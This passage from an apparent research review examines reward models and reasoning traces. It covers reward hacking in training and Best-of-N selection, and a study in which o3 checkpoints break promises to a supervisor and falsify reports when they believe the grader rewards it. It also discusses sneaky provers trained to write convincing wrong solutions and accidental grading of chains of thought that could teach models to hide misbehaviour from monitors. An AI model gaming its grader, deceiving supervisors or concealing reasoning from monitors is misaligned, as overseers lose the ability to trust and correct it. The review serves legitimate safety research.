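The conditional reward model did better than the answer check without using any answers during policy training, although training the reward model itself required labelled solutions. Nearly half of its lead in the average comes from four problems in AIME 2024, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The figures for the ordinary PRM and PQM are close to the 71.8% that Cheng and colleagues measured for the same policy before training. They don't show a collapse, probably because they come from versions saved before it happened.

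Training was stable for as long as the researchers ran it, but it might have failed later, since training with the worst-score rule also looked stable until step 270. A reward that is never positive could in principle favour very short responses, because they have fewer steps to lose points on. To prevent this, the PRM would have to score a response with no solution as unlikely to be correct, and few of the solutions it was trained on look like that.

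### A reward for line count that didn't cause padding

Rewarding a surface feature doesn't always lead a model to produce more and more of it. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 short reward programs and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on each. One of the best programs only counted lines of reasoning, giving 3 points for three or more, 2 for two and 1 for one, regardless of their content.

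The trained policy's solutions to 1,319 GSM8K problems averaged only 6.1 lines, even though rewarding line count seems to encourage padding. Correct solutions averaged 6.5 lines and wrong ones 5.5, and the correct solutions contained arithmetic more often. The policy's accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 43.8% for a policy trained without the line count.

Padding didn't help because the reward stopped growing at three lines and always included an answer check, worth 3 points for a right answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. A rule that a programmer can read is also easier to cap than a trained reward model, whose hidden preferences may have no upper limit. The audit would be more convincing if it compared line counts with those of the policy trained without this reward, because a policy that always wrote six lines would have had nothing to gain from padding.

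Three of the 50 rewards from the same search left the policy far worse than it was with the basic rewards alone. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this to heavy penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right, and that dominated training before the policy had found anything worth reinforcing. This is the opposite of padding, but in both cases the policy responds to whichever part of the reward is easiest to change.

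### Picking from too many candidates

Reward hacking doesn't require training. In Best-of-N, a larger batch gives the reward model more chances to overrate a candidate. Suppose one response in 200 is wrong but has a quirk that makes it score higher than every ordinary response. A batch of 16 has an 8% chance of containing such a response, and a batch of 512 has a 92% chance. As the batch grows, accuracy can therefore rise at first, because more good candidates appear, and then fall. The limit on Best-of-N for yes-or-no verdicts only allows accuracy to level off, not fall, because a verdict can't rank a bad response above a good one.

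Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a small preference reward model trained on general conversations. They increased N from 1 to 512. They also tested a remedy that lowers the score of unfamiliar responses. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses from the policy. Its prediction error on a new response measures how unusual that response is, and the corrected score is

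r − λ × (prediction error),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy in percent. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult tasks, mostly outside mathematics.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
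| Familiarity alone, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Accuracy falls from its peak by a tenth on GSM8K, a quarter on MATH500 and nine tenths on BIG-Bench Hard. The penalty prevents most of the loss on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar response works better, so using the score made selection worse at N = 512.

Yu and colleagues give an example in which Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The top-ranked response in a batch of 1,000 correctly calculates that David does 100 pounds, and then halves David's amount instead of Sarah's to get Raymond's. The response is long, numbered and carefully explained, but its answer of 50 is wrong. With the penalty, it drops to 996th place, and a short, correct solution to another problem rises from 976th to first.

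The long response also ignored an instruction to put the answer on a final line in a set format, while the short one followed it. Formatting errors may therefore explain some of the drop in accuracy. An accuracy of 11.5% on MATH500 is very low for this policy, which suggests that many answers failed because of their format. The penalty could also lower the score of a correct but unusual solution, since it can't distinguish an original argument from a strange one.

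Reward models trained on mathematics give better results. Cheng and colleagues used their PRM to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset and got 62.6% right, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, an ordinary PRM chose a correct solution for 54.2% of MATH500 problems when given 8 candidates. This rose only to 54.6% with 128 candidates, although the share of problems with at least one correct candidate grew from 73.8% to 90.2%.

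An experiment in the same paper links over-selection to the training labels. The researchers trained their conditional reward model several times, always with labels for whether the final answer was right, and varied how many of the wrong solutions also had their first error marked. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved.

| Error locations used | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
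| None | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| All | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

When the reward model was trained without error locations, its choices got steadily worse as the number of candidates grew, whereas training with all the error locations made them improve and then level off. So a reward model that learns only which solutions ended well can be fairly good at choosing among eight candidates but much worse among 128. Final-answer labels don't always cause such a large drop, since an ordinary ORM in the same study lost only about 2 points between N = 8 and N = 128. The error locations all came from Monte Carlo labels, which helped a great deal even though they are far from perfect.

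### Policies that side with their grader

A policy can learn to repeat itself or say "Thank you." without any knowledge of reward models, because training makes high-scoring text more likely. A more capable policy might form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

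Reward-seeking is hard to spot, because a policy that wants to please its grader and a policy that wants to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers therefore changed what the policy believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

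logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't),

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the policy sides with the grader.

The researchers tested whose preference the policy followed when the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law about three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the policy sided with the grader more often as the run went on. Its choices between two other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on some of the other tests.

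One task tests honesty. The policy has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version (%) | Late version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40 | 87 |
| Honesty | 24 | 9 |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed otherwise. A second test, in which the policy could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

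Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, after training each to please a known party. The method correctly identified the copies trained to please the grader and the leadership. The copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, which the researchers attributed to weak training. They also applied the method to a version of the model trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

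None of these experiments used a PRM. The tasks were about code and honesty, and the grader described in the documents was a fictional program that marks code. One could run the same test on mathematical reasoning, using documents that say, for example, that a proof grader prefers many short steps while users prefer a few long ones. A policy that changed the layout of its solutions to suit the grader would be responding to what it had learned about the reward model from the documents. New blind spots in the reward model could then affect the policy's traces as soon as it learned about them, without thousands of trial solutions.

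## Does this pressure make reasoning harder to check?

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways within one solution, and later in training its text became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

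No reward model scored this text, so a policy's reasoning can become harder to check even without one. Checkability here means how reliably a given checker can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning by reading it. The reward may come from an answer check, a scorer that reads the text, or people's approval, and each may affect checkability differently.

### Rewarding only the answer

Human accuracy dropped most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes. Some of the drop may come from the time limit, since a solution that works through the problem three times takes longer to read. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with as much time as they needed.

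Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two other properties: whether a policy's answer depends on its reasoning, and whether that reasoning is clear enough for another model to get the answer from it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answer-only rewards on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and problems that a program can grade.

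The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace off after its first k tokens and makes the policy answer at once. Let p(k) be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and p(T) the probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed from k = 1 to T,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer or some other one, so

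JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

CIR is 0 if the policy is as sure of its answer before reasoning as it is at the end. If the probability is 0.1 for the first three quarters of the trace and 0.9 after that, CIR is 0.28, because JS(0.1, 0.9) is 0.37 with natural logarithms. CIR can also be low when the policy needed the reasoning. If the policy works out the answer in the first quarter of the trace and spends the rest checking it, CIR is only 0.09.

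The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). The researchers remove the answer from the trace wherever it appears and have GPT-4o mini answer twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise,

where q is the question, t′ is the trace without the answer, and ŷ is GPT-4o mini's answer. This resembles the test that deletes the question from a reward model's input, and it has the same weakness. A trace that repeats the whole question can score 1 without containing any reasoning. A clear argument for a wrong answer can also score 1, so SR doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the mistake. A score near 0 is more informative, although real readers usually have the question in front of them.

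Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. This supports the paper's claim that answer-only rewards don't guarantee reasoning of this kind, but it doesn't show that they usually damage it. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and SR fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. Tasks with low values before training tended to have low values afterward. On geometry problems, the trained policy calculated slopes and intersections that a reader could check, but on matrix puzzles its traces shrank to vague plans while its accuracy improved.

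To test whether the policy needed its reasoning, the researchers retrained it on the same tasks to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about 5 points better on average than reasoning. Where either measure had ended high, reasoning did about 18 points better. The policy could evidently learn the first group of tasks without a reasoning trace, which makes the innocent explanation of low CIR unlikely for that group.

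The finding may not generalize beyond the tasks and models tested. A policy has little need for a trace on a puzzle it can answer directly, but it may have to write down intermediate results to make progress on a hard mathematical problem. The policies had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model before this training.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the policy on a few traces by o3-mini, with the answers left out, before the answer-only training. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero:

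| Example traces used first | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also ended higher with the larger sets of examples, at roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% with none. The same reward therefore led to very different traces, depending on how the policy wrote when training began.

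The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Adding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. SR rose even when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question from the traces before measuring it, so the policy hadn't simply learned to repeat the question.

### A reward for useful reasoning that produced emptier traces

A later experiment with CIR as a reward went badly. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle. Compared with using the answer reward alone, adding CIR shortened the average trace from 1,890 tokens to 316. The share of steps that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged informative fell from 52% to 31%, and accuracy on five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle fell from 41.8% to 34.2%.

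The formula for CIR makes this hack possible because it gives a higher reward to traces that leave everything useful until the end. Suppose a trace contains nothing useful until its last line, which states the answer. The probability of the answer stays at 0.1 almost to the end and then jumps to 0.9, so CIR is close to 0.37. If a trace makes steady progress instead, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in its first, middle and final thirds, CIR is only 0.16.

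Yu, Chen and colleagues also tested a reward for cases where inserting an error into the policy's reasoning trace changes its answer. A policy that corrects the error gets less reward. The share of traces containing words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%, and the share of steps that tried out a calculation on a number puzzle fell from 80% to 31%. The reward made answers depend more on the trace, partly by discouraging the policy from checking it.

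The poor results with CIR conflict with those of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, whose policies wrote more intermediate steps when CIR was part of the reward. The two studies used different policies and tasks, and the later one gave the extra reward only for correct answers. The hack is therefore not inevitable, but a measure useful for describing traces can fail as a training target.

*CRoS* proposes shuffling the lines of a trace instead of deleting or changing them. Its score is

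F = ℓ(s) − average of ℓ(s̃),

where s is the original trace, s̃ is a shuffled copy, and ℓ is the average log probability per token that a frozen copy of the untrained policy gives to the answer. If ℓ is −0.2 for the original and −1.5 and −0.9 for two shuffled copies, F is 1.0. Correct solutions to the same problem then receive extra reward according to how they rank on F.

With this reward, accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles rose to 46.8%, and traces stayed about as long as with the answer reward alone. The traces also acknowledged outside influences more often. In one test, the researchers added a hint to the question, such as a professor's suggested answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the policy's answer. The trace acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 18.8% after training on answers alone and 10.7% after training with CIR. When a trace leaves out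 the hint, a reader who doesn't know about it may take the trace for a full account of how the policy reached its answer.

However, the policy trained with *CRoS* also followed hints more than any of the others. It was less likely to decline unanswerable questions than the policy trained on answers alone. Yu, Chen and colleagues suspect that this comes with relying more on the trace, because an answer that appears there tends to end up in the final response.

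Shuffling has weaknesses of its own. A proof by cases may read equally well in any order, so it would get a low score even if every case matters. A policy could also raise its score by listing several candidate answers so that only their order shows which one it kept. *CRoS* doesn't report this hack, but its main experiments used a small policy and two kinds of puzzle.

### Training a prover against a small verifier

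None of these rewards measures whether a reader can catch a wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues trained for this directly with a prover-verifier game, in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. They define checkability by two conditions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
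- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind can write.

Real models can meet these conditions only approximately. To test soundness, the researchers prompt the prover to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. Both roles earn reward for convincing solutions, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. In each round, the researchers first train a verifier on a mix of solutions from the original prover and earlier rounds. They then reset the prover to its original weights and train it against that verifier.

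The reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch average. If v is zero or less, the reward is −1. If v is positive, the reward is v when the solution fits the prover's role (correct, for the helpful prover) and −v when it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes a wrong solution with v = 0.6 and two correct ones with v = 0.4 and v = −1.0. Their rewards are −0.6, 0.4 and −1, so the correct solution that scored below average gets the lowest reward.

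Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle flaw, such as a wrong translation of the problem's words into an equation. The researchers also trained separate attackers, including one rewarded only for a high score. When the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute, after the first round no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A learned scorer can therefore become much harder to exploit if its developers keep retraining it on solutions that fool it.

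Over the rounds, the game also made human readers faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although their verdicts were never part of the reward. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. Restarting from the original weights may have kept the writing closer to human solutions. But later rounds involved longer training and produced solutions that were easier to judge, so restarting can't be the whole explanation.

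Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and it produced accurate but hard-to-read solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

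The cost was accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only on answers, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kim and Lee try to avoid this cost by using two models. A solver learns only to get right answers, and a translator then rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and grade-school problems:

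| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Single prover, as in the original game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy is necessarily close to the solver's. Whether the translations are easier to check is less clear, because Kim and Lee didn't test this with people. They report only that the text generally became shorter and more structured. Their single prover also did far worse relative to the solver than the original prover had, perhaps because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

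A test with people should include the 43% of problems that the solver gets wrong, because the translator then has to argue for a wrong answer. The reward is apparently meant to discourage convincing arguments in these cases, but it penalises above-average arguments less than below-average ones. A below-average argument gets −2, while an above-average one gets minus its standardised score, and that score can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four.

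### Rewarding human approval

The prover-verifier game uses known answers to deny the helpful reward to wrong solutions, even convincing ones. A policy rewarded for human approval has no such check. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and half of the policy's solutions are right. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 60% would raise its approval rate by 5.5 points. If its accuracy stayed at 50% but it made its wrong solutions convincing enough that reviewers accepted 60% of them, its approval rate would rise by 10 points.

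The sneaky prover provides some indirect evidence that this could happen. It was trained only to fool a small model, but people also became worse at judging its solutions over the rounds of training. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, and the prover was told to give wrong solutions, so it can't establish how often a policy would learn to mislead people when it is rewarded for their approval.

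Kirchner and colleagues cite contrary evidence from debate, where Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models only to be persuasive and the models helped non-expert human judges. Judges in a debate also hear the opposing argument, which may expose a persuasive mistake. Neither experiment measured how rewarding human approval affects long mathematical traces, so it is an inference that this makes such traces harder to check.

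### Do laboratories score reasoning traces?

Developers use reasoning traces to look for signs that a model is misbehaving. If a grader reads the trace and lowers the reward for such signs, the model may learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally let some traces influence rewards.

At OpenAI, language models that graded the policy's work could see its traces during part of the training. The best public assessment is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that saw a draft of OpenAI's disclosure. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the trace.) According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

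OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm. Graders that saw the trace agreed with those that didn't about as often as graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. A general measure of how well monitors can use the traces also stayed fairly constant during training. The reviewer mostly agreed, but pointed out that neither test would reveal a rare effect. For example, the policy might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes and lose reward each time. That would be 15 episodes in a million (the review's figure is ten times too high), but in a very large training run it might be enough to stop the mentions. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed something of this kind.

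At Anthropic, the accident affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second of its kind, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic later estimated that reasoning traces had leaked into the rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and said new controls should bring this below 0.1%, as the trading platform Webull reported.

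Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same two models describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Answer-only rewards or the leaked traces could have contributed, but neither link is established.

Reasoning traces may become harder to monitor even if graders never read them. Redwood Research notes that rewards for a model's visible output can also change how it reasons, and that developers train some models on the output of earlier ones. A habit that makes traces harder to monitor could therefore spread from one model to the next.

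### Which checker?

Text that people can't follow may still be easy for a program to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose small trusted kernel checks every step. Lean's community library, Mathlib, covers much of mathematics in nearly two million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the day after its release, following several independent checks.

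A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to read the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both this proof and a later version by computer. The later version has 76,000 lines, which would take about 26 days to read at the same pace. Lean can check both versions, but only the second is short enough for a patient person to read. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that doesn't require reading the whole proof.

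Most reasoning traces are in ordinary language, so no kernel can check them, and developers often rely on weaker models instead. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well weaker models can follow the traces of 12 open reasoning models. They gave a weak model the first part of a trace, had it finish the problem, and averaged its accuracy over many cut-off points to get a measure they call transfer utility. If the weak model solved 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of problems after reading one, two, three and four quarters of each trace, transfer utility would be 50%.

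In a second test, weak models judged whether whole traces were right. Some of the wrong traces contained an error that a larger model had inserted, and others were the reasoning models' own failures. The table shows results for three of the most accurate models. The last two columns give the weak judges' F1 scores on competition mathematics.

| Model that wrote the traces | Own accuracy (%) | Transfer rank out of 12 | Judges' F1, planted errors | Judges' F1, own errors |
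|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Roytburg and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that the best-performing models write traces with the lowest transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B fits this description, but the other two models in the table don't. The reported correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, but the overall ranks of the 12 models give only −0.17, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models. The evidence is better that terse traces are harder for weak models to use, since transfer utility rose with trace length.

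On mathematics, traces with higher transfer utility were also easier to judge. When errors were planted in the traces, transfer utility had a rank correlation of 0.90 with precision (the share of traces flagged as wrong that really were wrong), and 0.84 after controlling for length. On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared after the same control, probably because the weak models lacked the facts needed to check even a clear trace.

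### From biased scores to uncheckable reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues also come closest to measuring whether reward models give higher scores to reasoning that is easy to check. They used two preference models and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to score traces from problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved. For individual traces, the correlation between reward model scores and transfer utility was between −0.09 and 0.02. These scores apparently depend very little on how easily a weak model can follow a trace.

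This doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained on those scores. The policy trained on the Qwen PRM collapsed to one empty sentence, which is no harder to check because any reader can see that it contains no solution. Elaborate but flawed solutions are more worrying, such as those from the policy trained on the small Skywork PRM. Rewording those solutions removed 43% of the gain in score.

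Researchers have found that reward models have biases, that policies exploit them, and that answer-only training can make solutions harder for people to judge. Nobody seems to have measured whether training on a PRM's scores makes readers accept more wrong solutions, so the link between a reward model's biases and reasoning that is harder to check is an inference. Pan and colleagues attribute length bias and unfaithful reasoning to the same tension between the reward and true reasoning quality, but they offer this as a way to organise known problems and make no formal predictions.

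One could measure the link by training three copies of a policy: one with an answer check, one with a PRM's scores, and one with both. Readers would then judge solutions to the same problems from each copy, half of them right and half wrong. Otherwise, a reader who accepted every solution from a policy with 90% accuracy would be right 90% of the time, however confusing the solutions were. If readers accepted more wrong solutions from the copy trained on PRM scores, they could also judge reworded versions, which would help show how much of the difference comes from style.
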